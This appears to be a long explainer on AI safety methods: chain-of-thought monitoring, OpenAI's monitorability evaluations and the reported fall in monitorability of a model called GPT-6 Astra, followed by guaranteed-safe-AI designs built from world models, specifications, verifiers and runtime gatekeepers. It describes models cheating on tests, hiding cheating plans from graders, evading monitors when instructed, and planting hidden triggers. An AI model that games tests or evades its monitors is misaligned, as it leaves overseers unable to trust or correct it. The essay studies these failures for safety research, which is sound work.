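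Inspecting a model's written reasoning should work best on hard tasks. A standard language model does a limited amount of computation for each token (a word or piece of a word) it writes. For longer calculations, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, much as a person needs paper to multiply two eight-digit numbers. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) cites earlier work in which difficult enough tasks forced models to put their reasoning into the text. It also explains that this opportunity is fragile, because developers could lose it by changing the rewards used in training or by adopting a design that reasons internally without words.

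Monitorability is a less demanding standard than faithfulness. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines it as a monitor's ability to predict properties of a model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that monitoring can fail because the text lacks the necessary information or because the monitor can't understand it. The text can still omit steps that the monitor can fill in. For example, a monitor can follow a long multiplication even if the model doesn't write that 2 × 2 = 4.

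In December 2025, OpenAI published 13 evaluations covering 24 test environments. Some work like the hint tests. Others use problems with only a few possible solutions, so researchers know which steps the model must have taken. The rest use tasks such as programming, where researchers can measure directly whether the model cheated.

The score, called g-mean², in its basic form multiplies the share of bad runs the monitor flags by the share of innocent runs it clears. A monitor that flags 90% of the bad runs and clears 80% of the innocent ones scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. One that flags every run scores 1 × 0 = 0.

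OpenAI found that monitors did substantially better in almost every setting when they read the chain of thought than when they saw only actions and final outputs. Longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. Exceptions included a test of whether a model's reasoning reveals that it is telling users what they want to hear, where monitorability was very low. Average monitorability changed little over two large training runs, but on some tasks that models could do with less reasoning, their reasoning became shorter and harder to monitor.

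OpenAI found that a smaller model given more time to reason could often match a larger model that reasoned briefly, and that the smaller one was easier to monitor. It called the extra computation a "monitorability tax". A developer can also ask a model afterwards whether it used a hint or did anything suspicious. This helped most when the monitor could read the model's new chain of thought as well as its reply.

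All of this is difficult to measure, and OpenAI's first set of results included a false alarm. Suppose a model picks the hinted answer in 9 of 30 runs without the hint and in 11 of 30 with it. The apparent effect is about 7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. If the hint had no effect, a monitor that reports none is correct, but it is scored as having failed.

This made monitorability appear to fall late in one training run, on a test of whether models deliberately underperform. Guan and colleagues fixed the method by using 60% of the runs to decide whether there was a real effect and the other 40% to calculate the score. The late results then had too few real effects to report.

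### Why developers keep graders away from the text

Developers train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and the training program strengthens whatever led to high scores. If a grader also reads the reasoning and penalises bad intentions, the model can learn to leave those intentions out of its reasoning while still behaving badly.

Suppose a model gets 1 point for writing a program that passes tests, and the grader subtracts 1 if the reasoning contains a plan to cheat. On a problem the model can't solve honestly, an honest attempt scores 0, cheating with a written plan scores 1 − 1 = 0, and cheating without one scores 1. Training therefore favours cheating without a written plan. If the grader never sees the reasoning, both kinds of cheating score 1. The model may still learn to cheat, but the scoring no longer favours leaving the plan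 out of the reasoning. If the plan is written there, developers can find it and repair the tests.

For this reason, Guan and colleagues say that OpenAI tries to avoid strong training pressure directly on chains of thought. Other pressures remain. OpenAI points out that length limits reward a model for reasoning less, that a model may do better by avoiding lines of thought that tend to end in low scores, and that the text may drift during training.

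Developers can also expose chains of thought to graders by accident, as OpenAI did in some of the training for its recent models. OpenAI investigated and did not find that this had damaged monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis.

If developers leave the reasoning text alone, they also don't train it to stay readable. In the LessWrong discussion *OpenAI detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models*, a reader noticed that a model had begun to drop common words such as "the" and "is", perhaps to save space. The text was mostly coherent but harder to follow.

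### The fall in GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable broadly available model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stated that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, gives the details.

A monitor that read only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning, mainly because Astra writes less reasoning and sometimes none. The gap mostly closed when OpenAI compared longer texts of equal length, but it remained in two test environments. In both, information that OpenAI had planted shifted Astra's answers, but the justification in its reasoning appeared independent of that information. Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol, but monitors that saw everything generally did worse. OpenAI was already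 using the corrected scoring method, so the statistical error behind the earlier false alarm is unlikely to explain the result.

OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also measured two abilities that could make monitoring harder. One is control over the chain of thought, such as writing it in lower-case letters when told to. OpenAI had published a study, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, in March 2026. The struggle was reassuring because a model that can't control the style of its reasoning probably can't shape the content to mislead a monitor either. The other ability is solving problems without written reasoning. The institute rated mathematics competition problems by how long they take a person, and looked for the length at which the model succeeds half the time.

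| Measurement | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens that obeyed an instruction about the text (OpenAI) | 1.7% | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Reasoning texts that obeyed such an instruction (UK AI Security Institute) | not given | 48% | 93% |
| Length of problem solved without written reasoning (UK AI Security Institute) | not given | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

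The institute warned that the 30.9-minute estimate may be too high, because Astra might have met some of the problems in training. The institute did not test whether Astra evades monitors. When OpenAI instructed Astra to misbehave without being noticed, OpenAI's monitors sometimes failed to catch it.

OpenAI stressed that its findings came largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. It also found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning a hard task requires inside unrelated text. These qualifications are important, but monitorability also fell in ordinary tests, where nobody had asked the model to hide anything.

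The cause is in dispute. OpenAI is fairly confident that it was not any significant grading of the chain of thought, and quite confident that architecture changes did not cause the increase in control. It found that control increased along with Astra's ability to work without written reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical commentary on LessWrong, argues that greater ability can't be the whole explanation because the decline is much larger than earlier trends suggested. It adds that reinforcement learning reduced models' control over their reasoning in OpenAI's March study, whereas Astra's control grew as that training went on.

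OpenAI's Astra model uses a new architecture, the looped Transformer, to some extent. A looped Transformer passes its internal results through the same layers more than once before it writes the next token, so it can do more computation between words. Several experts who spoke to Fortune for *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique so far that nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting nonprofit AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

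The outlook for monitoring is worse if OpenAI is right about the cause than if its critics are. A developer can reverse a bad training choice, but if greater ability alone reduces monitorability, each stronger model will probably be harder to monitor than the last. OpenAI says it will not accept further losses beyond an unspecified limit without new ways of showing that a model is aligned. It is also studying alternatives, including monitors that read a network's internal activity.

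### Systems made of many short calls

Conjecture and Ought wanted to divide work among many small model calls. A short call may contain little or no chain of thought, so a monitor has less to read. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) proposes that developers who rely on monitoring should have to establish that the model has no dangerous capabilities without a chain of thought, and that monitors can detect any dangerous capability the chain of thought adds. A system of short calls depends mostly on the first condition, which Astra's results make harder to establish. A designer might assume a step involves only a moment's work when the model is doing something in it that would take a person half an hour.

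Dividing the work into separate calls has an advantage over one long chain of thought, because the programmer controls what each call receives. If the insurer's second call receives only the text written by the first, that text is a complete record of what passed between them. Someone would still have to understand the text, and it doesn't record what happened inside either call. In a single chain of thought, the model can also use internal results from earlier words to produce later ones, and the text may not reveal those results.

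The second call might also ignore the text and rely on what it learned in training. MIRI's idea of editing a thought to see whether the story changes suggests an easy test. The insurer could replace the quoted clause with one that excludes the claim. If the model still approves the payment, the quotation did not affect the decision. A program could run this test on thousands of old claims.

The more steps a system takes, the more likely it is that at least one of its stated reasons is not the real one. If each of ten stated reasons has an independent 90% chance of being real, all ten are real in only about 35% of cases (0.9¹⁰). A reviewer can still use the reasons to find mistakes, but shouldn't treat a complete set of plausible ones as proof that the system worked as described.

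The evidence supports dividing work into steps to catch errors and limit what a system can do, but not treating a network as understood because its steps are short and its explanations are clear. Limits that code enforces, such as the "yes" or "no" filter in the literature review, would work just as well if the model wrote no explanation.

Designers should therefore use the weakest model that can do each step, as OpenAI's results on smaller models also suggest, and repeat their tests whenever they change the model. The institute estimates that switching from Sol to Astra would let each call do more than eight times as much work without writing anything down.

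The outputs of some steps are harder to check. A program can confirm that a clause is in a policy, but no similar check can confirm that a proposed drug is safe or that a plan for a power grid won't cause a blackout. A reviewer who has only the model's explanation for such a step is relying on that explanation being faithful, and splitting it into smaller pieces doesn't change that. The designer needs a way to check the output that works even if the explanation is false.

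## How a world model, a specification and a verifier work together

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of designs for checking what an AI system will do without relying on the system's own explanation. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues named and defined the family in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Such a system comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, which may be a proof that it never causes a certain kind of harm or an upper limit on the probability that it does.

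The guarantee requires three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification is a formal statement of which effects are acceptable. The verifier establishes that the system meets the specification in the world model.

Under the definition, the specification should reflect how much risk society is willing to accept, ideally after public deliberation. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and if it can't be exact, it should allow for too many possibilities rather than too few. The verifier must give a proof, a bound or something comparable. This condition is looser than the word "guaranteed" suggests, because it also admits estimates that are certain to be right only as computing time grows without limit.

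Formally, a guaranteed safe AI system has four elements, ⟨π, m, ψ, V⟩. The policy π is the AI's rule for choosing actions from what it has seen and done so far. The world model m takes a state and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. It returns a set because the modellers may not know which distribution is right. The specification ψ gives the policy and model a score between 0 and 1, such as the probability that someone gets hurt. The verifier V calculates or estimates that score, which must fall within a permitted range.

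### A controller that nobody has to understand

Suppose a neural network controls the temperature of a tank in a chemical plant. Let x be the number of degrees above or below the target, and let u be the number of degrees by which the network heats or cools the tank over the next hour. The network can pick any u between −1 and 1. The engineers believe that half of any deviation fades within an hour, so their world model is

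next x = 0.5x + u

The specification is that the size of x never exceeds 3, and the tank starts within 2 degrees of the target.

If x is between −2 and 2, the deviation an hour later is at most 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2 degrees. The same reasoning applies to every later hour, so the deviation never reaches 3 degrees. This holds whether the network is well trained, untrained or adversarial, because the proof assumes only one thing about the network, that u stays between −1 and 1. A line of ordinary code between the network and the heater can enforce that.

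Suppose the tank has better insulation than the engineers thought, and the true factor is 0.8 instead of 0.5. From 2 degrees, the network can push the deviation to 0.8 × 2 + 1 = 2.6, and an hour later to 0.8 × 2.6 + 1 = 3.08. This violates the specification, although the proof contains no mistake.

The engineers could have protected themselves by having the model allow any factor from 0 to ⅔. They could still prove the specification, because ⅔ × 3 + 1 = 3. To allow factors up to 0.8, they would have to limit u to between −0.6 and 0.6, since 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 = 3. The network would then correct the temperature more slowly.

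Dalrymple and colleagues describe their approach as agnostic about how developers produced the core AI, which may remain impossible to interpret. People inspect the equation, the limit of 3 degrees and the proof instead of the AI itself. This drops MIRI's requirement that developers account for all the powerful computation in a system. Nora Ammann, who now directs the British research programme on these designs, makes the same point in its 2026 plan, *Safeguarded AI*. Ammann expects trust to rest increasingly on the specifications and assumptions as AI takes over more of the search for proofs, so people need to audit those with particular care.

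Inspecting the model may be much easier than inspecting the AI. The rules of chess fit on a page, while a program that plays chess well is far more complicated. But people know the rules of chess exactly because they invented them, whereas the engineers had to estimate how fast their tank cools. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that it is an empirical question whether the model or the policy is easier to understand, and that the answer may differ between fields.

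### One decision, from proposal to action

The tank proof covers everything the network could do, so nobody has to check its decisions one at a time. For a more complicated system, a proof that covers every case may need far too much computation, but the verifier can instead check each decision as it arises. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's original plan, calls this safeguard a gatekeeper, which lets an AI act only within limits that people have agreed for the task.

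Suppose the engineers now allow for factors up to 0.8 but want the network to keep its full range. The tank is 2.6 degrees too warm, and the network proposes u = 1. The verifier calculates the worst case in the model, 0.8 × 2.6 + 1 = 3.08 degrees, so the gatekeeper blocks the action. The network then proposes u = 0.5. The gatekeeper releases this action because the worst case is 2.58 degrees and the network will still have a safe option next hour, since the deviation shrinks whenever the heater and cooler are off. Neither decision depends on why the network proposed heating a tank that was already too warm.

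Verifying a power grid or a delivery network would take much more than one multiplication. The AI would have to supply a proof certificate, which is evidence that a small, trusted program can check. Dalrymple wants to use powerful AI models for the difficult search for a proof, because the checker will reject a bad proof whoever wrote it. The same kind of AI could help experts write the world model, but the checker wouldn't catch mistakes there, just as it would have accepted the proof about the tank with the wrong factor in it.

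A runtime monitor can catch some errors of that kind. It compares the model's predictions with the sensor readings and switches to a backup controller if they disagree. In the tank example, the original model predicts that a deviation of 2 degrees will stay at 2 degrees when u = 1. The thermometer shows a deviation of 2.6 degrees, so the monitor switches to a backup that turns off the heater and cooler. The deviation then falls to 2.08 degrees and to about 1.66, and never reaches 3.08. The backup is safe for any factor between 0 and 1, so it depends on a much weaker assumption than the network's proof did.

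The rescue succeeds because the engineers proved a limit of 2 degrees when they needed only 3, and the spare degree gave the monitor an hour to act. If the specification had been 2.5 degrees, the first sign of trouble would already have been a violation. A monitor is of little use against harm that happens in one step, such as the release of a dangerous pathogen.

The backup also has to suit the task. Dalrymple and colleagues note that nobody can safely switch off the controller of a moving car, so the backup would have to bring the car to a safe state. They also suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or shut down. A shorter period makes the proof easier because it has to cover fewer future steps.

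### Where the design came from

Dalrymple and colleagues trace the three-part structure as far back as the General Problem Solver, a program that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described in 1961. Engineers have long used formal verification, meaning mathematical proof that a design has a stated property, on computer chips and critical software. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes the usual procedure, in which the engineer supplies a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to prove. Some tools also return a certificate when they find that the property holds.

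AI makes the model of the environment much harder to write. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) pointed out in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* that ordinary software is correct or incorrect relative to a fixed, known machine. For example, researchers have proved strong guarantees against crashes for seL4, the core of an operating system. A robot, however, works in surroundings that its designers know only in part. Russell also contributed to work on what the specification should contain. In this work, the AI and a person share a goal that only the person knows, and researchers could try to prove that the AI benefits the person.

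Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the chips, so in 2023 Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed extending proofs down to the hardware. They would start with simple sensors, memory and processors that provably meet their specifications, then combine them into larger systems whose proofs build on those of the parts.

The most direct predecessor is the Open Agency Architecture, which David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, published in December 2022. Much like MIRI before him, he wanted an AI system that could end the period of acute risk without causing a catastrophe itself. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* separates the work into learning a world model and finding out what people want, planning with that model, and acting in real time. davidad cited MuZero, a DeepMind program that plans its moves in games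 with a learned model, as evidence that a system with separate parts can be very capable.

The name reflects the work of Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early ideas about nanotechnology. *The Open Agency Model* argues that big tasks such as building a factory or developing a drug already involve separate planning, decisions, execution and auditing, and that merging them into one opaque process would gain nothing. Drexler proposes keeping these roles separate, and davidad added a formal model and a proof.

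davidad's plan depended on several hypotheses:

- People can fully understand a world model that is accurate enough to end the acute risk period.
- People can also write down a set of conditions in that model that make an existential catastrophe unlikely, and an AI can meet them.
- A verifier can become efficient enough, soon enough, to check powerful AI systems against the model.
- Developers can limit how far ahead an AI plans, so that it avoids locking in the future.

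He found all of these assumptions plausible and expected developers to discover any false one before deployment. That is too optimistic about the first assumption. Developers would notice if a verifier was too slow, but they could miss a wrong factor in a world model that looks complete.

davidad has since called the post largely outdated, though he still considers his later work an open agency architecture. At the AI summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, he, Russell, Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio realised how similar their research plans were, and this led to the joint paper of 2024.

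### Whether testing could do the same job

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot give enough confidence in a powerful AI system. They cite ChatGPT, which testers examined in detail for several months, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. A test uses a finite list of prompts, so passing it gives little evidence about how the system will respond to other prompts. A developer, or someone who tampers with the training, could also plant a hidden trigger that is cryptographically hard to find.

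Rare failures are also hard to rule out by testing. Dalrymple and colleagues write that if a self-driving car travels a million miles without a failure, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. Even that is generous, because a car that fails at random once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of a clean first million. Ruling out that rate with 95% confidence takes about three million clean miles, and ruling out one failure in a billion miles takes about three billion. The calculation assumes that future driving will resemble the tests, which may be false if people start to drive more aggressively around autonomous cars. More test miles also won't help if an AI can recognise tests and behave well only during them.

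A proof covers cases that nobody has tried, but engineers can't use it to discover that their tank has a factor of 0.8. They could find that out by warming the tank, switching everything off and measuring its temperature an hour later. Testing the network might take much longer to reveal the problem, because a network that usually behaves sensibly may go a year without pushing in the wrong direction twice in a row. The tank also can't behave differently because someone is watching. It therefore makes sense to test the world model and prove things about the AI.

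Dalrymple and colleagues cite bridges to show what theory can achieve. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later brought the collapse rate below 0.4% per decade. But that theory relies on measurements of real materials, so the example supports using well-tested models at least as much as it supports using proof.

Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to symbols, not to the world. Engineers who verified the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021 proved only that the program was free of certain internal faults, and nothing about the landing itself. Dickson reports that about half of Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk, so removing all the software risk would reduce the failure rate only from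 about 50% to 40%. He expects proofs to provide, at best, guarantees about rough approximations of an AI's behaviour over short periods.

Dalrymple and colleagues had already replied to this kind of objection. They argue that every safety method depends on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit, so a regulator can challenge them. They add that an AI can be dangerous only if it can plan reliably, which suggests that the world is predictable enough to model. The first reply is a good reason to prefer explicit assumptions, but it doesn't show that the resulting guarantee is strong. The second shows at most that an AI could have an accurate model, which people might not be able to read.

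A guarantee can also account for the chance that the model is wrong. If that chance is at most ε at each step, a system that is provably safe in the model stays safe for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. When ε is 0.001, this bound is about 90% for 100 steps but 37% for 1,000, so a guarantee over many steps requires an extremely accurate model.

The formula also applies only if ε holds in every state the AI brings about, and a capable AI may bring about the states where the model is least accurate. A commenter on davidad's original post warned that anything able to find a good enough policy would put "adversarial pressure" on the theorem. In the tank, random heating and cooling would rarely expose the wrong factor, but a network that chose its actions to break the limit could do so in two hours.

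The case for proof is strongest where people built the environment and know its rules. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends verifying that an AI agent can operate only in approved systems and that access controls decide which files a process can read. One of Dickson's critics similarly objected that he had attacked the idea of simulating whole human bodies when Dalrymple and colleagues had also proposed narrower guarantees, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. That proof would need a model of the machine and a list of forbidden sequences, but no model of the human body. It would not protect against dangerous sequences missing from the list.

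## Building a world model that people can check

A proof about a DNA synthesiser can use a small world model because the machine does one job and its makers know how it works. Most useful AI systems would need a larger one. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) gives the example of a robot that must deliver packages in a busy warehouse without hitting workers or other robots. Its world model must cover forklifts, shelves and people, and someone must be able to find the mistakes in it.

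### Six levels

Dalrymple and colleagues rate kinds of world model from 0 to 5 by how much safety each would give if developers managed to build it. The table applies their scale to the warehouse robot.

| Level | World model | In the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions stay hidden in the training data and the design | Engineers train the robot on recordings of past deliveries |
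| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network predicts the next few seconds of video |
| 2 | A learned system that generates causal models, which people test against models they already have | Engineers check that the system gives enough weight to their own account of forklift traffic |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Engineers read and approve every rule about forklifts, doors and brakes |
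| 4 | A model with a proof that it is a sound simplification of the laws of physics | A proof derives the braking rule from physics |
| 5 | None; the specification holds in every possible world | The software never commands a speed above 1 metre per second |

A causal model describes which events tend to occur together and what would happen if someone intervened. Forklifts and open loading doors may often appear together in the recordings, but engineers need a causal model to work out whether closing the doors would keep the forklifts away.

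A Level 1 simulator may predict very well, but nobody can read it to find out where it will fail. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned models, warns that realistic video can conceal physical errors and that a model may keep only the information its task requires. For example, training a network to predict delivery times does little to make it represent a worker behind a shelf if the worker doesn't affect those times.

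The test at Level 2 helps only where people already have a good model. A system could give proper weight to everything in the engineers' textbooks and still be wrong about a part of the warehouse that no engineer has studied. At Level 3 the experts read the whole model, so they can at least notice that its description of that part is based on a guess.

Level 4 requires a simplification that allows everything that can really happen. Suppose engineers divide a corridor into one-metre squares, and the robot moves forward 0.3 metres at each step. A robot in square 1 may still be there after one step or may have crossed into square 2, so the model must allow both. After ten steps the model allows every square up to 11, although the robot can't really have passed square 4. If a worker is standing in square 8, the engineers can't prove that the robot stops short of her, even though it does. Squares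 of 0.1 metres would solve this, because each step would then move the robot exactly three squares, but the warehouse floor would need a hundred times as many squares.

Computer memory shows why soundness matters. Programmers normally assume that a row of memory keeps its contents until a program writes to it. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program accesses some rows in a pattern that flips bits in neighboring rows. Steve Omohundro discusses Rowhammer in the comments on *Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024), a list of projects for the field. He thinks a full solution will probably need a model of the chip's electromagnetic and material physics.

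Level 5 gives the most certainty but covers the least. The robot could obey its speed limit everywhere and still run into someone, and a rule against collisions requires a model that includes people. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore expect designers to mix levels in one system, using strong models of the machinery and weaker ones of the people around it.

### Writing the model

Engineers have written world models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, and scientists have done so for epidemics and particle physics. Dalrymple and colleagues think this method gives the best understanding of a model's assumptions and limits, and they place its results at Level 4 or 5. That seems generous. An epidemic model relies on assumptions about how often people meet that nobody has derived from physics, so it looks more like Level 3 by the paper's own definitions. Dalrymple and colleagues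 accept that handwritten models of human users, the world economy or a sensitive ecosystem may not be accurate enough.

A language model could write much of the world model as a probabilistic program, which is ordinary code that also makes random choices with stated probabilities. For the warehouse, one line might give a forklift a 2% chance of entering the corridor each minute, and another might keep it there for one to three minutes. A manager could read this and object that forklifts come far more often in the morning. Dalrymple and colleagues expect such programs to be fairly readable because language models learn from code that people wrote. Developers could also require that a program change little when translated into English and back. They think the main difficulty would be making the predictions accurate. Another option is to train a network to weigh many possible theories against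 the data, as in Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI.

Researchers have tested programs as world models mostly in games and small simulations. In *WorldCoder* (2024), Hao Tang, Darren Key and Kevin Ellis had a language model write Python code that explained what an agent had seen so far. The agent worked in grid worlds and on simple planning tasks, and it needed less experience than agents trained by deep reinforcement learning.

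*PoE-World*, by Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), extended this approach to two Atari games, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. It replaces the single program with many short ones and multiplies their predictions, giving some programs more weight than others. Suppose two programs with equal weight predict whether a ball will go left or right. One gives left a probability of 0.8 and the other gives it 0.6. Multiplying gives 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 for left and 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 for right, so the combined probability of left is 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.08), or about 86%. Each short program is easy to read, but it is harder to predict what hundreds of them will do together. Conjecture's understood parts had the same problem.

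Google DeepMind's *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, by Lehrach and colleagues (2025), gave a language model the written rules of a game and some example play. The model wrote a program that lists the legal moves and computes the next position, and a standard search method then used the program to choose moves. The researchers tried ten games, including four they had invented for the test. In nine of the ten, the method did at least as well as the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing moves directly.

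Winning games doesn't show that a world model is accurate enough for a safety proof. A program with one rare rule wrong may still beat most opponents, but a proof that relies on that rule doesn't hold when the rule applies. Games are also unusually easy to model, because someone can write down all the rules and a computer can play a million times. A city that wants to predict how drivers will respond to a bridge closure has no such rules, and it can't close the bridge a thousand times to find out. Markets are even harder to model, because traders who learn how an AI system predicts them will change what they do.

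Delgrange has proposed a way to move towards more open settings. When an agent meets something new, a language model writes a program to describe it, and a verifier checks the program against a specification and returns any counterexamples. The language model revises the program, the agent acts on it and gathers more data, and the cycle repeats. If boxes block a corridor, for instance, the language model rewrites the program without that route. Delgrange offers this as a research agenda and reports no experiments.

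As with the tank, the verifier can't detect errors in the model, such as a missing forklift. Developers can find those only by comparing the model with the new data. Delgrange also suggests using the verifier's results as a reward for training the language model. This could be dangerous if done carelessly, because the easiest way to write a model in which the robot never hits a forklift is to leave out the forklifts. Developers would have to reward accurate predictions at least as strongly as successful proofs.

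Delgrange describes a related problem with shortcuts. A robot trained mostly in the main corridor may find a quicker route it has rarely used, and its model may predict that the route is safe because no forklift happened to pass during those few visits. The verifier should treat the route as uncertified until the robot has more data. According to Delgrange, current methods of estimating a model's error don't handle this well because they often assume that the data stay the same or that the agent has already explored everywhere.

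### Joining models together

Specialists already model parts of the warehouse in their own ways. An electrical engineer might describe the robot's battery with differential equations, and a logistics planner might describe the arrival of orders as a Markov process, in which the chance of the next event depends only on the current state. To find out whether the robot could run out of power in a fire exit on a busy day, someone has to combine the two models.

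The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds the British Safeguarded AI programme, has paid teams of theorists to look for a common mathematical language in which specialists could do this. Nora Ammann's 2026 plan for the programme bases the language on category theory, a branch of mathematics about how structures fit together. The language should handle continuous quantities, discrete quantities and chance, and let people state which probabilities they don't know. Ammann compares the planned language to Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model, which became the basis of most modern databases. As of May 2026, the teams had yet to deliver a reference definition.

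A common language could catch many mistakes where models connect, such as a battery model that works in hours feeding a schedule that works in minutes. It would help less when a connection is missing. The battery model might assume a temperature of 20 °C while the schedule keeps the loading doors open all winter. Each specialist's model would be correct, but the combined model would overestimate how far the robot can travel.

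Ammann's list of possible applications ranges from medical devices and power grids to climate and macroeconomic models. The plan aims to make the scientific models easier to audit and more useful for decisions, but not to achieve certified autonomy with them. According to the plan, verification of these models may have to check for consistency instead of correctness. Someone might therefore prove that a model of the economy doesn't contradict itself or the data it draws on, but this wouldn't guarantee what an AI system would do to a real economy.

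### Unknown probabilities and unpredictable people

A world model has to represent both Bayesian uncertainty, where the modellers assign a probability to each possibility, and Knightian uncertainty, where they know the possibilities but have no good basis for assigning probabilities to them.

The choice between the two can decide whether a system passes. Suppose the specification allows at most a 1% chance that a worker steps in front of the robot during a crossing. The chance is 0.1% on a careful shift and 5% on a careless one. If the engineers believe that 90% of shifts are careful, the overall chance is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%, and the robot passes. If they have no idea how many shifts are careful, the verifier has to assume the worst case of 5%, and the robot fails. The first answer is more useful to the warehouse, but it depends on the 90% figure, which may be a guess.

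People are the hardest part of most models. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate, and they note that such a model would itself be an AGI. They propose that the model list a set of actions each person might take, without probabilities, instead of predicting what each person will do. The verifier then has to show that the system is safe whichever of those actions people take.

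For example, the engineers might assume only that a worker moves at no more than 2 metres per second, in any direction. The robot travels at 1 metre per second and can stop within a second. In that second the worker can cover 2 metres and the robot at most 1, so if the robot brakes whenever anyone comes within 3 metres, it will stop before they touch. The engineers don't need to know whether the worker is distracted, in a hurry or deliberately stepping into the robot's path.

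This makes the robot stop often, and in a crowded aisle it might never move. The set also has to be wide enough to include running. A worker running at 5 metres per second can cover 5 metres while the robot covers 1, so the safe distance becomes 6 metres, and a robot that waits until someone is 3 metres away will brake too late.

This method works well when physics limits what people can do, such as how fast they can walk. No similar limit applies to a chatbot's readers, who might ignore its answer, post it online or use it to hurt someone. If the world model accounts for all of these possibilities, the verifier will reject almost any useful answer. To leave some out, the modellers would have to predict what readers will do, which they were trying to avoid.

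### How long a guarantee lasts

The previous section gave (1 − ε)ⁿ as a lower bound on the probability that a guarantee holds over n steps, where ε is the maximum chance of a modelling error at each step. Over 1,000 steps, this bound is about 0.37 when ε is 0.001 and about 0.999 when ε is 0.000001.

A thousand steps may cover only a short time. A robot that makes one decision a second takes a thousand steps in less than 17 minutes and about 31.5 million in a year. At an error rate of one in a million, the bound for a full year is practically zero. The proof then no longer gives any assurance that the robot won't hit someone, although a collision isn't certain, since most errors in a model do no harm.

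To keep the bound at 99.9% for a year, ε would have to be about 3 in 100 billion. To establish that with 95% confidence by testing alone, engineers would need to watch a robot for about 3,000 years without seeing an error in the model. They could run many robots at once or renew the guarantee each day with fresh data, but for most systems the evidence for such a small ε would have to come from well-established theory.

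The formula is also correct only if ε limits the chance of an error at each step given that there has been none so far. Suppose that exactly one step in every thousand brings an event the model doesn't cover, and nobody knows which. Each step, taken by itself, has a 0.001 chance of being the bad one, so the formula would give a 37% chance of getting through all thousand steps without an error, when the true chance is zero. If the modellers know only the overall chance for each step, the safe bound is 1 − nε, which here is 1 − 1,000 × 0.001 = 0.

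Wang and colleagues note that errors can accumulate over a predicted sequence of events, and that planners can favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. If the robot compares 100 routes and the model is wrong about only one, but the mistake makes that route look quickest, the robot will choose it every time. The model's error rate would be 1% on randomly chosen routes but 100% on the routes the robot takes.

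### Dickson's case against physical models

In his 2024 critique, Andrew Dickson warned that proofs apply to symbols and not to the world. He also argued that the most serious threats are far too complex to model. For example, he thinks that determining precisely whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating the virus in a human body over several years. In 2022, researchers simulated one unusually simple cell of about two billion atoms for 20 minutes of its life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them more complicated.

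Even a perfect simulator would need data on the body's starting state. In 2024, Google scientists finished a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, which took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes. The researchers had checked only a few hundred of the fragment's 57,000 cells by hand. Dalrymple and colleagues had conceded part of this point in a footnote, which said that physics alone can't establish whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells that researchers have to infer cautiously from data.

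Dickson didn't expect AI to close the gap in time. AI is getting better at finding proofs, but he saw little evidence that it would soon make the models or collect the data. Experts have already spent millions of hours on those problems, and he doubted that adding AI systems with only human-level ability would transform the work. He also asked how a buyer could tell that a physical synthesiser matches the one described in the proof and has no faulty part or secret backdoor. That would take repeated physical inspections, which AI companies might refuse.

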